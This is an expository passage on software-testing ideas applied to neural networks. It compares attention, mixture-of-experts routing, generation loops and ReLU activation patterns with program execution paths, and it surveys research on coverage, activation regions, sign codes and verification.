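Attention moves information between tokens. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give the standard formula:

attention(q, k, v) = softmax(qkᵀ / √d) v

The current token's query q is compared with the other tokens' keys k to score how well they match, and the values v hold the information those tokens pass along. The constant d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006.

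This is routing without a branch, because even the token with the lowest score supplies 0.6 per cent of the mixture. A fault in how the model represents that token can therefore still affect the output slightly. A model that generates text from left to right does give later tokens a weight of exactly zero, but that weight depends on their position, not their content, so changing the words will not change it.

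Coverage of attention would have to record which tokens receive the weight. A layer contains several attention heads, which are separate copies of the operation running in parallel. For each head, a tester could record whether any test sends most of the weight to the previous token, to the first token or to one far back. The forum commenter who doubted that coverage could work suggested a search of this kind, for inputs that use connections with very low attention scores.

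Ren and colleagues adapted neuron coverage to transformers by counting the outputs of the attention heads and of the layered networks. They leave out the queries, keys and values, which they treat as intermediate factors, so their count does not show which tokens the information came from. In the simplest form of the count, an output is active when it is above zero, but many of these outputs pass through no activation function, so nothing in the network switches when they cross zero.

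### Mixture-of-experts layers

In many recent models, each token uses only some of the weights. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the layered network inside a transformer block with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportions set by the router. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, note that the ten highest-ranked models with published designs all worked this way when they were writing. This selection of experts provides some control flow to test, although Guo and colleagues consider testing techniques based on control flow unsuitable for neural networks.

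The router in one DeepSeek model selects 6 of 64 experts in each layer, which allows about 75 million different sets per layer. The selection can change the result abruptly, as an if-statement can. When two experts swap places at the cut-off, one's contribution replaces the other's, and neither contribution has to be near zero. Some designs also include shared experts, which run for every token and so resemble code outside any if-statement.

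The router only computes weighted sums, so Ye and colleagues could split the numbers entering a layer into a control part, which determines the choice of expert, and a content part, which cannot affect it. Given the control part, a simple predictor correctly predicted the layer's top expert about 99 per cent of the time, but the next layer's only about 35 per cent. Given the content part, it predicted the next layer's top expert 65 to 75 per cent of the time. They conclude that experts rework the content into the next control signal, much as a program computes a variable before testing it. The results also fit a simpler explanation. The next router weighs its inputs differently, so it may respond to content that was already there, without any expert having to change it.

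*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines an expert path as the list of top-scoring experts a token visits, one per layer. With N experts in each of L layers, there are Nᴸ possible paths, but tokens are concentrated in a small fraction of them. Ye and colleagues followed about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through nine middle layers of a model with 32 experts per layer. If all 35 trillion possible paths were equally likely, only one or two pairs of tokens would share a path. Instead, they found many groups of tokens that shared a path and made sense together. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. In another model, a colon took visibly different paths in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a time of day.

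Other results also suggest that routing depends on a token's meaning. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the model sent the word "bank" to mostly different experts in "muddy river bank" and "the central bank", with an overlap of one in seven at the first two of three stages. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that in 29 of 36 configurations, routing differed less between languages in the middle layers than in the outer ones, as expected if the middle layers sort tokens by meaning. But it found no consistent link between language-dependent routing and better predictions.

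Not every step of a path reflects a meaningful choice. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that the router favours whatever the subject. In the early layers of one model, one to four experts out of 128 received between 14 and 54 per cent of the routing weight. Other choices depend on small differences in the router's scores. When *EAC-MoE* (2025) compressed the DeepSeek model's weights to two bits each, the rounding changed which experts the router picked, but 95.9 per cent of the experts that were no longer picked still ranked in the top 16. A difference about as small as a rounding error can therefore send two tokens down different paths.

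In some designs, a token's path also depends on the other tokens in the text. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the usual arrangement, where each token goes to its best-matching experts, with one where each expert processes a fixed number of its best-matching tokens. In the second, adding a sentence elsewhere in the text can mean that an expert no longer processes a given token. A test would then have to specify the surrounding text to determine which path it covers.

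A router can also have a fault found in ordinary code, where the condition is wrong but the instructions it leads to are correct. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, point out that training scores only the route the model took and never compares it with the alternatives. They retrained the router in the last layer of two models and left every expert unchanged. This changed how often the models solved competition mathematics problems within a given number of attempts, which suggests that some of the failures came from the choice of expert rather than the experts' abilities.

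### Counting experts

The simplest measure, expert coverage, is the share of experts that at least one test reaches. It is closer to statement coverage than neuron coverage is, because the computer did not run the experts that the tests missed. But it approaches 100 per cent very quickly. *Geometric Routing* found that 50 batches of ordinary text left only 3 of 8,192 experts unused. Ying and colleagues, who studied 13 models, counted an expert only if at least one of its neurons made a large contribution, and the share was still typically above 90 per cent. They also counted neurons, which is a finer measure, and found that 600 questions from three subjects exercised about as much of a model as 900 from one subject.

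An expert is also too large a unit to stand for one behaviour. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) shows that the neurons that matter inside an expert vary with the subject of the text, more than routing alone can explain. So two tests may reach the same expert but exercise different parts of it, just as two calls to a long function may run different lines.

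A narrow test set, such as one made up only of programming tasks, can leave many experts almost unused. *MoE-Spec* (2026) measured routing over small batches of candidate tokens in a model with 64 experts per layer. Eight experts received over 90 per cent of the routing probability for programming tasks, while it took 24 to reach that share for summarising news articles.

Work on compressing models has taken expert coverage further than work on testing them. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, and engineers choose how to round the weights by running sample texts and recording each expert's inputs. According to *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, typical samples activate only some of the experts, and the rarely used ones have larger errors. The model's developers therefore wrote prompts from many fields, which activated nearly all the experts.

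*EAQuant* (2025) turns this into a rule. It starts with about 524,000 tokens and adds text until every expert has received a set number, for instance twice the average. For a layer that picks 6 of 64 experts for each token, that is about 98,000 tokens per expert. A single visit would be of little use here, since *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) explains that an expert needs at least as many tokens as it has inputs. With fewer, some directions of its input go unmeasured.

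Reaching more experts does not always help. In *QuantaSpike* (2026), a more diverse set of sample texts reached many more experts but did not change how well the compressed model predicted text. This was a small side experiment, and its evaluation may have rarely used the additional experts.

### Generation as a loop

Whatever its layers look like, a language model writes text inside a loop:

```
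repeat
    run the network on the text so far
    choose the next token
    add it to the text
until the token is the end marker or the text is too long
```

This is ordinary code with an ordinary branch, and it is easy to test. One run that ends with the marker and one that hits the length limit are enough for MC/DC on the last line. We learn very little about the model from covering these five lines, because the network's output determines when the marker appears.

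The loop also turns small differences into large ones. Choosing a token is a discrete step even if everything inside the network is smooth. If two candidates are almost tied, a tiny change can change which one is chosen, and the network then processes a different text on every later pass. The number of possible paths grows with each token, as it does with each pass through a loop in a program. In a model with 48 mixture-of-experts layers, an answer of 15,000 tokens involves 720,000 routing decisions.

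Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *RTAQ*, found parts of a network that seem to help determine whether it leaves the loop. They studied reasoning models, which write out their working, produce a marker to end it and then give an answer. When engineers compress these models to about two bits per weight, they often fail to stop. With one standard compression method, up to 47 per cent of the remaining errors came from working that never ended.

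Choi and colleagues recorded which experts ran just before the closing marker and selected those that ran in at least 80 per cent of cases. These made up about 2 per cent of the experts in each of three models. In one model, an average of 83 per cent of the group ran at the closing position, compared with 5 to 7 per cent during the working. The high figure is expected, because they chose the group for running there, but the contrast with the rest of the working is informative. However, a line break always came right before the marker, and at other line breaks 41 per cent of the group ran, so part of the pattern is a response to line breaks rather than to the decision to stop.

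They then compressed the models again but stored these experts with three bits per weight. On a programming benchmark where runaway working was common, responses averaged 37,500 tokens, compared with 43,100 under the same budget without protection for these experts. On a set of science questions, where about 95 per cent of responses already ended properly, protection made responses slightly longer, but more of the finished ones were correct.

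Three of the four usual measures of an expert's importance had ranked this group of experts only a little above the middle. Those measures average over all the tokens in a text, and each response has only one closing position, so what happens there has little effect on the average. Average coverage per token would have the same problem, so a tester who wants to check how a model ends its responses has to count the experts that run at the closing position separately.

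## Activation patterns as execution paths

For a plain ReLU network, without attention or experts, the comparison between activation patterns and execution paths holds exactly. Inputs that share a pattern go through the same arithmetic, which we can write as one short formula. It is much less clear whether the patterns sort inputs into meaningful groups.

### One formula for each pattern

Once we know which neurons in a ReLU network are on, only multiplication and addition remain. In the three-neuron network, the input (0.25, 0.25) switches on all three neurons, so we can drop the ReLUs and add up the terms:

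output = x + y − 2(1 − x − y) = 3x + 3y − 2

The formula holds for every input inside the triangle where x > 0, y > 0 and x + y < 1. Beyond the line x + y = 1, h3 is off, its term vanishes, and the output is x + y. Each of the seven possible patterns has its own formula:

| h1, h2, h3 | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | x > 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 | 3x + 3y − 2 |
| on, on, off | x > 0, y > 0, x + y ≥ 1 | x + y |
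| off, on, on | x ≤ 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 | 2x + 3y − 2 |
| on, off, on | x > 0, y ≤ 0, x + y < 1 | 3x + 2y − 2 |
| off, off, on | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 2x + 2y − 2 |
| off, on, off | x ≤ 0, x + y ≥ 1 | y |
| on, off, off | y ≤ 0, x + y ≥ 1 | x |

The same thing happens in larger networks. Let x now stand for the whole list of inputs, W₁, W₂ and W₃ for the weights of each layer arranged as matrices, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the biases. For a given pattern, let D₁ be the matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each first-layer neuron that is on and zeros everywhere else, and let D₂ do the same for the second layer. Applying the ReLUs then has the same effect as multiplying by D₁ or D₂, so a network with two hidden layers computes

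f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + c₁) + c₂) + c₃

Multiplying this out gives f(x) = Ax + b, where

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

b = W₃D₂W₂D₁c₁ + W₃D₂c₂ + c₃

Such a function, a weighted sum plus a constant, is called affine. The weights and biases are the same for every input, and the pattern determines D₁ and D₂, so it also determines A and b.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that each activation region, the set of inputs with a given pattern, is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. If two photographs share a pattern, every blend of the two also shares it. Program paths have no such restriction. For example, the condition "x is even" sends 2 and 4 down one path and 3, which lies between them, down another.

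### Rewriting a network as a decision tree

A decision tree tests one condition at a time, with each test depending on the earlier results, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. We can convert a ReLU network into a decision tree by testing the sign of each first-layer neuron's sum, then each second-layer neuron's, and so on. Each leaf corresponds to an activation pattern and holds that pattern's formula.

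The tests for later layers differ from branch to branch. In the earlier example with two hidden layers, the first-layer neurons compute 4x + y, −2y and y − x, and one second-layer neuron weights their outputs by 2, −7 and 1. On the branch where only the middle neuron is off, the second-layer sum is 2(4x + y) + (y − x) = 7x + 3y. On the branch where only the middle neuron is on, the sum is 14y. The tree has to test 7x + 3y > 0 on the first branch and 14y > 0 on the second, although the network uses a single neuron for both.

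*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent decision tree. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, makes the same claim for any activation function, but concedes that a smooth function such as GELU would require infinitely many branches.

On a very small network, the tree is a good explanation. Aytekin trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons to compute x² for numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. It used leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero. Four neurons give 16 leaves, but most are unreachable because they would require, for example, x to be both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Five leaves remain, and we can write them as an ordinary program:

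```
if x < -1.16        return -3.67x - 3.22
else if x < 0.11    return -1.00x - 0.12
else if x < 0.32    return  2.37x - 0.50
else if x < 1       return  0.55x + 0.09
else                return  3.47x - 2.83
```

The program makes the network's mistakes easy to find. The network returns −0.12 for the square of 0 and treats positive and negative numbers differently. Above 1, its output follows a straight line, so it returns about 32 for the square of 10.

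This stops working almost as soon as the network grows. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units leads to at least 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion, before we remove the unreachable ones. The tests also become unreadable. For a digit image of 784 pixels, each test compares a weighted sum of up to 784 numbers with zero.

The tree is so large because it writes out each branch separately, whereas the network's branches share weights. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, studied a related kind of network whose output is constant on each region, and showed that this sharing lets M neurons represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Listing every path through an ordinary program would expand it in the same way, since thirty if-statements fit on a page but can produce about a billion paths.

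Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, keep the tree manageable by building only the branches that the training data reach, so an input with a new activation pattern needs a new branch. On three small tabular datasets, including measurements of irises, their trees gave the same outputs as the networks up to rounding error. They extrapolate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take between 3 and 30 minutes, compared with about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years for an earlier method, though it might still need hundreds of gigabytes of memory. They also concede that people may find the trees too complex to understand, and they use the trees mainly to calculate how much each input contributed to the output.

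### How many regions a network has

With one hidden layer, counting regions is a problem in geometry. Each neuron switches along a straight line if there are two inputs, or along a flat surface if there are more. According to Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, m such surfaces in general position divide a space of n dimensions into

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

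regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For three neurons and two inputs, that is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as in the table above. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2ᵐ patterns occur.

A deep network can have far more regions than a shallow one with the same number of neurons. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) uses two neurons, and its output climbs from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If we feed this output into a second copy, the result climbs and falls twice, and with a third copy it climbs and falls four times. Ten copies use 20 neurons and cut the interval into 1,024 regions, whereas a single hidden layer of 20 neurons can cut a line into at most 21.

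Hanin and Rolnick asked whether typical networks come anywhere near this worst case. Their theorem concerns a network with N neurons, n inputs and random weights and biases. It bounds the average number of regions inside a cube of input space, divided by the cube's volume:

average regions per unit of volume ≤ (TN)ⁿ / n! if N ≥ n

average regions per unit of volume ≤ 2ᴺ if N ≤ n

Depth does not appear in the formula, though it can affect the constant T. The theorem has several conditions:

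- The weights and biases must vary continuously, so that no exact value has a positive probability.
- The biases must not bunch too tightly around any value, even once we know the weights.
- The neurons' sums must not, on average, change too steeply as the input changes.
- The network must not use the same weight in several places, as many image recognisers do.
- The cube must be larger than a certain minimum size.

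T depends on how tightly the biases bunch and how steep the sums are.

The case of a single input shows why the bound is plausible. A neuron creates a new region each time its sum crosses zero. To create many regions, the sum has to rise and fall through zero repeatedly, which requires either very steep slopes or a bias that happens to suit the oscillations. The ten copies above have such a bias because we chose their weights by hand, but random weights are unlikely to produce one.

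The theorem allows weights to be correlated, so it can apply to trained networks, but nothing guarantees that T stays small during training. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted the regions in actual networks. For a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons, N is 96 and n is 2. With T set to 1, which their informal argument suggests for the total across the whole plane, the estimate is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, compared with 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸) on/off combinations of the neurons. Before training, the networks had about 4,608 regions. Hanin and Rolnick then trained them to memorise random labels for random points, a task for which more regions should help. The number of regions rose, but only to a small multiple of its starting value, and training failed when there was too much to memorise.

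A tester could cover 4,608 regions with 4,608 inputs. But a network that reads digit images has 784 input dimensions rather than two. With 96 neurons, it falls under the second line of the theorem, where the bound is 2⁹⁶ per unit of volume, no better than counting every combination. With 10,000 neurons and T set to 1, the first line gives about 10¹²⁰⁵, which is a tiny fraction of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but still more than any test set could cover. Hanin and Rolnick's counts on image networks are so small because they looked only along lines and planes through the space of images. Their result is good evidence that depth adds few regions, but it does not make full pattern coverage practical, and Sun and colleagues were right to call that goal intractable.

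Many of these regions presumably contain only noise images that no camera would produce. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) therefore measures the density of regions near the data instead of their total number.

### How often real inputs share a pattern

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, found that images rarely share an activation pattern. They passed standard sets of digit images and small photographs through a range of trained networks and computed a redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, for n images that fall in m regions. The ratio was close to zero in almost every case, so nearly every image had a region to itself. Only very narrow networks put many images in the same region. In the other networks, a tester who ignored the empty regions would still have almost as many regions to cover as images.

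Full-pattern coverage therefore does little more than count the test images, which is also the weakness of top-k patterns. The pruned decision tree has a similar problem, because it would need a new branch for almost every new photograph.

Random inputs, by contrast, showed more than 80 per cent redundancy. He and colleagues suggest that training shrinks the regions around the data and leaves distant ones mostly unchanged. A simpler explanation may be that the random inputs lay much closer together than real digits do. The team drew the random inputs from a ball of radius 1 around the all-zero image. If they used Euclidean distance, a typical pixel in a 784-pixel image would be only about 0.04 from zero.

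Images rarely shared an exact activation pattern, but images of the same class had similar patterns. He et al. classified each digit by finding the most similar patterns among digits with known labels. This method correctly classified 98.6 to 99.5 per cent of digits, depending on which of five image recognisers produced the patterns. Pixel similarity can't fully explain this result, although similar pixels might produce similar patterns in any network. In an untrained network, almost every digit also had its own pattern, but the patterns predicted the class poorly. Patterns from later layers alone predicted the class better than patterns from the first layer, and more images shared them.

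So a pattern from the last layers might be a more useful kind of path. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, grouped digits by their pattern in the last hidden layer. If the network gave different answers within a group, they split the group by the pattern in the previous layer, and kept moving back a layer at a time as long as splitting helped to separate the answers. The groups contained three to five digits on average, but a few held as many as 2,000. Most misclassified digits ended up alone in a group.

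The large groups here most closely resemble a program path that many inputs follow. The isolated errors are weaker evidence than they look, because the method would tend to isolate misclassified digits even if the patterns had no special connection with mistakes. It keeps splitting groups with mixed answers, and a misclassified digit often resembles digits that receive a different answer.

### Neighbouring regions with nearly the same formula

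A path through a program usually groups inputs that somebody decided to treat alike. A tax program, for instance, might send people below a certain income down one path and everyone else down another because the law exempts only the first group. A boundary between a network's activation regions need not mark any such deliberate distinction.

We can see this by changing one weight in the three-neuron network. In the original network, the output changes from 3x + 3y − 2 to x + y when h3 switches off, so the slope changes substantially. If h3's outgoing weight were −0.002 instead of −2, the two formulas would be 1.002x + 1.002y − 0.002 and x + y. The network would still have seven regions, and pattern coverage would still require a test in each, but the two formulas would be the same for most purposes.

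Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, measured how much the boundaries matter in trained image recognisers. They moved along short loops through shifted copies of a training image and counted the regions they crossed. They also measured how far the network's output deviated from a straight line between the two ends of each segment. This deviation is zero if the network uses one affine formula along the whole segment. The rank correlation between the number of regions crossed and the deviation was only −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the network and how it was trained. If every boundary marked an important change, loops that crossed more regions should have shown more deviation.

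They then trained wider and wider versions of one network on photographs, a fifth of which had wrong labels. The number of regions along the loops kept rising. The deviation rose until the network was just wide enough to fit all the labels, then fell, and so did the error on new photographs. The widest networks had more regions, but their formulas differed less from one region to the next. A tester who counts patterns in such a network is counting many distinctions that barely affect the output.

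### The polytope lens

One response is to study groups of neighbouring regions to understand what a network has learned, as Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They treat the activations in one hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network, so the later neurons divide that layer's space into polytopes. Two polytopes that share a side usually differ in the state of a single neuron, and their affine formulas should be similar unless that neuron has unusually large weights. On this view, a feature is a cluster of nearby polytopes with similar formulas.

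Black and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on the image recogniser InceptionV1 and on versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The first was that regions would have clearer meanings than neurons, which often respond to unrelated things. When they grouped pieces of text by on/off pattern alone, many groups made sense, such as one containing "http" and "https" and another containing different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. But clustering the activations themselves also gave sensible groups, as did looking for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. The directions kept their meaning across many regions. On/off patterns therefore preserve much of the meaning, but these results give little reason to prefer them to activations or directions. GPT-2 also uses GELU, so its patterns mark only approximate regions.

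The second prediction was that the network would place more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues counted how many neurons differed between two images and divided by the distance between their activations, because images that are farther apart naturally have more boundaries between them. The prediction held in the trained network but not in an untrained one, and the effect grew stronger towards the output. The difference was statistically very clear but small, so most of the boundaries evidently have little to do with the class.

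To test the third prediction, Black and colleagues multiplied all the activations in a layer by a growing number, which eventually changes the network's answer. For a picture of a cougar, for example, the answer changed to cheetah. They expected the answer to change where boundaries were dense. But boundaries were densest in the other direction, between the original activations and zero, and the answer often changed where there were few. They count this prediction as only partly supported and say they are unsure whether the polytope view is worth its added complexity.

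The affine formulas explain how an answer can change without the input crossing a boundary, as it did between (0.25, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.4) in the three-neuron network. The formula 3x + 3y − 2 changes sign along the line x + y = 2/3, which runs through the middle of the triangle. A tester who tries one input in the triangle and gets the right class has covered the pattern but has not checked the inputs on the other side of that line.

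## How much of the computation the activation pattern fixes

An activation pattern fixes the formula that a ReLU network applies, but the same formula can put two inputs in different classes. Still, in many trained image classifiers, the pattern alone contains nearly all the information needed to pick the class. This is the strongest evidence for comparing patterns with execution paths, but it is weaker evidence about how the network arrives at its answers.

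### A sum over chains of connections

A ReLU neuron's weights determine both whether the neuron is on and what it outputs when it is. In *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) gave each neuron a separate set of weights for each role. One set controls a gate, which multiplies the neuron's output by 1 or 0, and the other computes the output. Gradient descent can't adjust the gate's weights, because a tiny change to them almost never opens or closes the gate. Fiat and colleagues therefore left the gate weights at random values and trained only the others. With one hidden layer, these networks often performed about as well as ordinary ReLU networks.

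Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, took the idea to deeper networks. If we write each ReLU as a gate multiplied by a sum, the whole network consists of multiplications and additions, and we can multiply out the brackets. Each resulting term follows one chain of connections, which starts at an input, passes through one neuron in every hidden layer and ends at the output. The network's output is the total over all chains:

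output = sum over chains p of x(p) · A(p) · v(p)

Here x(p) is the input where the chain starts, and v(p) is the product of the weights along it. A(p) is the product of the gates, so it is 1 if every neuron on the chain is on and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves out biases, which would only add chains that start partway through the network.

The earlier network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 chains. When the input is (0, 1), the chains from the first input to the first neuron in the second hidden layer contribute nothing, because the first input is 0. Of the chains from the second input to that neuron, the one through the first neuron of the first layer contributes 1 · 1 · 2 = 2, and the one through the third contributes 1 · 1 · 1 = 1. The one through the second would contribute 1 · (−2) · (−7) = 14, but that neuron is off. The total is 3, as before.

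A program follows a single path each time it runs, whereas a network adds up many chains at once. One of Lakshminarayanan and Singh's digit recognisers had 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 neurons, which makes about 210 billion chains. If an image turns on half the neurons in each layer, 13 billion chains are active. The counterpart of a program's path is therefore the whole set of active chains, which the activation pattern determines. When a neuron switches on or off, all the active chains through it are gained or lost together. Their contributions add up to zero at that moment, because the neuron's sum is zero.

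The number of active chains that two inputs share measures how similarly the network handles them. If two images have 90 per cent of their active neurons in common in each of four hidden layers, they share about 66 per cent of their active chains (0.9⁴). Lakshminarayanan and Singh studied infinitely wide networks with fixed gates and independent random starting weights. They proved that what such a network learns depends on its inputs only through one number for each pair, which is the similarity of the inputs themselves multiplied by the number of active chains they share.

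### Frozen gates and new weights

Because real networks have finite width, Lakshminarayanan and Singh also ran an experiment. They trained an ordinary ReLU network and froze it, then built a second network of the same shape with fresh random weights and no ReLUs. For each image, the frozen network's activation pattern determined which neurons in the second network were on, and they trained only the second network's weights. For comparison, they repeated the experiment using activation patterns from an untrained frozen network.

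The table gives the share of test images classified correctly, averaged over five runs. The photographs are small, in colour, and divided into ten classes. SGD and Adam are two versions of the usual training procedure, and "averaging" means the network averages its final features over the whole image.

| Task and network | Random gates | Gates from a trained network | Ordinary ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
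| Digits, Adam | 96.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Photographs, averaging, Adam | 67.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Photographs, no averaging, Adam | 64.9% | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| Photographs, no averaging, SGD | 58.9% | 63.1% | 67.0% |

The learned gates closed 95 per cent of the gap between random gates and the ordinary network in the second row, but only about half of it in the last row. The gates improved steadily during training. The second network reached 72 per cent with gates taken from a network after 10 passes through the training photographs, and 79.4 per cent with gates taken after 60 passes. Lakshminarayanan and Singh concluded that almost all the useful information is stored in the gates.

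The second network also received the image, so it might have learned from the pixels as well as the gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, removed this possibility by giving the second network a constant input of 1 instead of the image. Its output then depended only on the on/off pattern, so two images with the same pattern had to get the same answer. Accuracy barely changed. It also held up when they shuffled the order in which the layers of gates were applied, which is hard to reconcile with the usual view that each layer builds on the features found by the previous one.

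These experiments show that a network can classify images from learned patterns, but not that the original network did so, because the second network has its own weights, fitted to the labels from scratch. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks* (2022) similarly notes that in networks with frozen gates, separating the gates from the weights changes nothing while the weights stay fixed, but the separated network diverges from the ordinary one as soon as training changes the weights.

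### Signs and magnitudes

More recent experiments intervene directly on trained networks. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each neuron's output into a sign and a magnitude, so that −0.15 becomes "negative" and 0.15. The signs of all the neurons together form the sign code. In a ReLU network, where the paper counts an output of zero as negative, the sign code is the activation pattern. The split also works for smooth activation functions such as GELU, SiLU and tanh (an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1).

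Göring and colleagues first asked whether the signs are enough to identify the class. For each test image, they took the signs in the last hidden layer, found the 15 training images whose signs differed in the fewest places, and chose the most common class among them. This classifier had no access to magnitudes, earlier layers or the network's own output. They tested it on 540 networks, covering three designs, four activation functions, three sets of images, five amounts of training data and three random starting points. Its accuracy was close to the network's own throughout. In a separate set of networks of many sizes, the match was poor in narrow or shallow networks and improved with both width and depth.

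The result extends what He and colleagues found with activation patterns to smooth activation functions. But it doesn't show that the network uses the signs. As Göring and colleagues point out, signs and magnitudes come from the same weights, so either could carry the information that matters. They therefore damaged each one separately:

- *Flipping signs.* They picked neurons at random in every hidden layer, reversed the signs of their outputs and kept the magnitudes. The damage then spread through the later layers.
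- *Randomising magnitudes.* They ran the undamaged network and saved every sign. They then replaced the magnitudes with random numbers and imposed the saved signs at every layer.

Flipping 20 per cent of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10 per cent, chance level for ten classes. This happened with all four activation functions, both in plain layered networks and in residual networks, where each block of layers adds its output to its input. Randomising every magnitude left the residual networks' accuracy at 93 to 95 per cent, about the same as before. The plain networks lost about 36 percentage points with ReLU, 34 with GELU and 32 with SiLU, but only 2 with tanh.

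Göring and colleagues attribute the difference between activation functions to symmetry. Tanh treats positive and negative sums alike, whereas the other three suppress negative ones. Replacing a suppressed neuron's magnitude with a random one of ordinary size therefore gives the neuron much more influence than it had. Taken literally, their formula even gives a negative output for a ReLU neuron that was off, although a ReLU's output is never negative.

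Göring and colleagues say they deliberately made the two kinds of damage unequal. If they had let the random magnitudes change the signs in later layers, they could not have separated the two effects. But holding the signs fixed also limits what the test can show. In a plain network with every magnitude replaced, the output depends only on the output weights, the random numbers and the saved signs of the last hidden layer. The earlier layers of the damaged run cannot affect the output, and the saved signs were computed in the original run using the original magnitudes.

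Flipping a sign is also a larger change than switching a neuron. If a ReLU neuron outputs 5, switching it off reduces its output to 0, but flipping its sign makes it −5. Real inputs switch a neuron only when its sum passes through zero, while the random flips affect strongly active neurons as often as weakly active ones. The collapse at 20 per cent is therefore compatible with what Gamba and colleagues found, that many boundaries between regions barely matter.

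Width helps explain why magnitudes can be discarded in the last layer. Göring and colleagues split each class's score into a part computed from each neuron's sign and its average magnitude for that sign, and a remainder. Suppose each neuron's sign favours the right class by 0.1 on average, while its exact magnitude adds independent noise of about 0.5. With 100 neurons, the signs give the right class a lead of 10, and the noise is typically about 5. With 10,000 neurons, the lead is 1,000 and the noise is about 50.

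Width is not enough if the signs don't favour the right class. In networks with one hidden layer, trained to read house numbers in photographs, the class picked by the first part of the score alone matched the full network's choice for fewer than 35 per cent of images, however wide the layer was. With six or more hidden layers of at least 64 neurons, it matched for more than 90 per cent.

In a last experiment, Göring and colleagues tested whether images of the same class need to have similar signs by training networks with a penalty for switching on the same neurons for different images of a class. A SiLU network with eight hidden layers still learned 97 per cent of its training images, but its accuracy on new images fell to about 40 per cent, half the usual figure. Networks with ReLU and GELU also did much worse. Göring and colleagues concede that the penalty may have damaged other things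 as well. But among networks trained without the penalty, those whose training images had same-class neighbours in sign code also tended to do better on new images.

All this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Göring and colleagues did not test language models, and their sign code leaves out attention weights, which have no sign to record.

### Patterns as specifications

If an activation pattern determines the class, it should be possible to prove that it does. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input meeting a stated condition can produce a forbidden output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers can in principle answer such questions exactly for ReLU networks, though many use approximate bounds to save time.

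Deciding what the verifier should prove is harder. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that what counts as correct is often clear for a program but not for a network. Someone who could define a handwritten 1 precisely would probably not need a network to recognise it. Researchers usually try to prove instead that small changes to a particular image leave the answer unchanged. This rules out adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a model get them wrong, but only very close to that image. The proof does not cover new images of the same digit, which lie much farther away.

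Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, used activation patterns to describe larger groups of inputs. For each digit, they listed the neurons that were on for at least 99 per cent of its training images and those that were off for at least 99 per cent, and ignored the rest. They then used the verifier Marabou to prove that every possible input matching the list for the digit 1 would be classified as a 1. The list matched 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 per cent, and no test image of any other digit. Fixing a neuron's state also makes verification easier, because its ReLU becomes a linear equation.

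We can do this by hand for the three-neuron network. If h3 is off, the output is x + y, y or x, depending on the other two neurons, and it is positive in each case. The partial pattern "h3 off" therefore guarantees the positive class across three of the seven regions. If h1 and h2 are both off, the output is always negative. But no pattern can guarantee the class of (0.25, 0.25), because it lies in the region where all three neurons are on, which contains inputs from both classes.

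A partial pattern that guarantees an answer resembles a statement about software such as "every path that fails the password check ends in a refusal". Two inputs can share a partial pattern without following exactly the same path, which matters because almost every image has its own full pattern.

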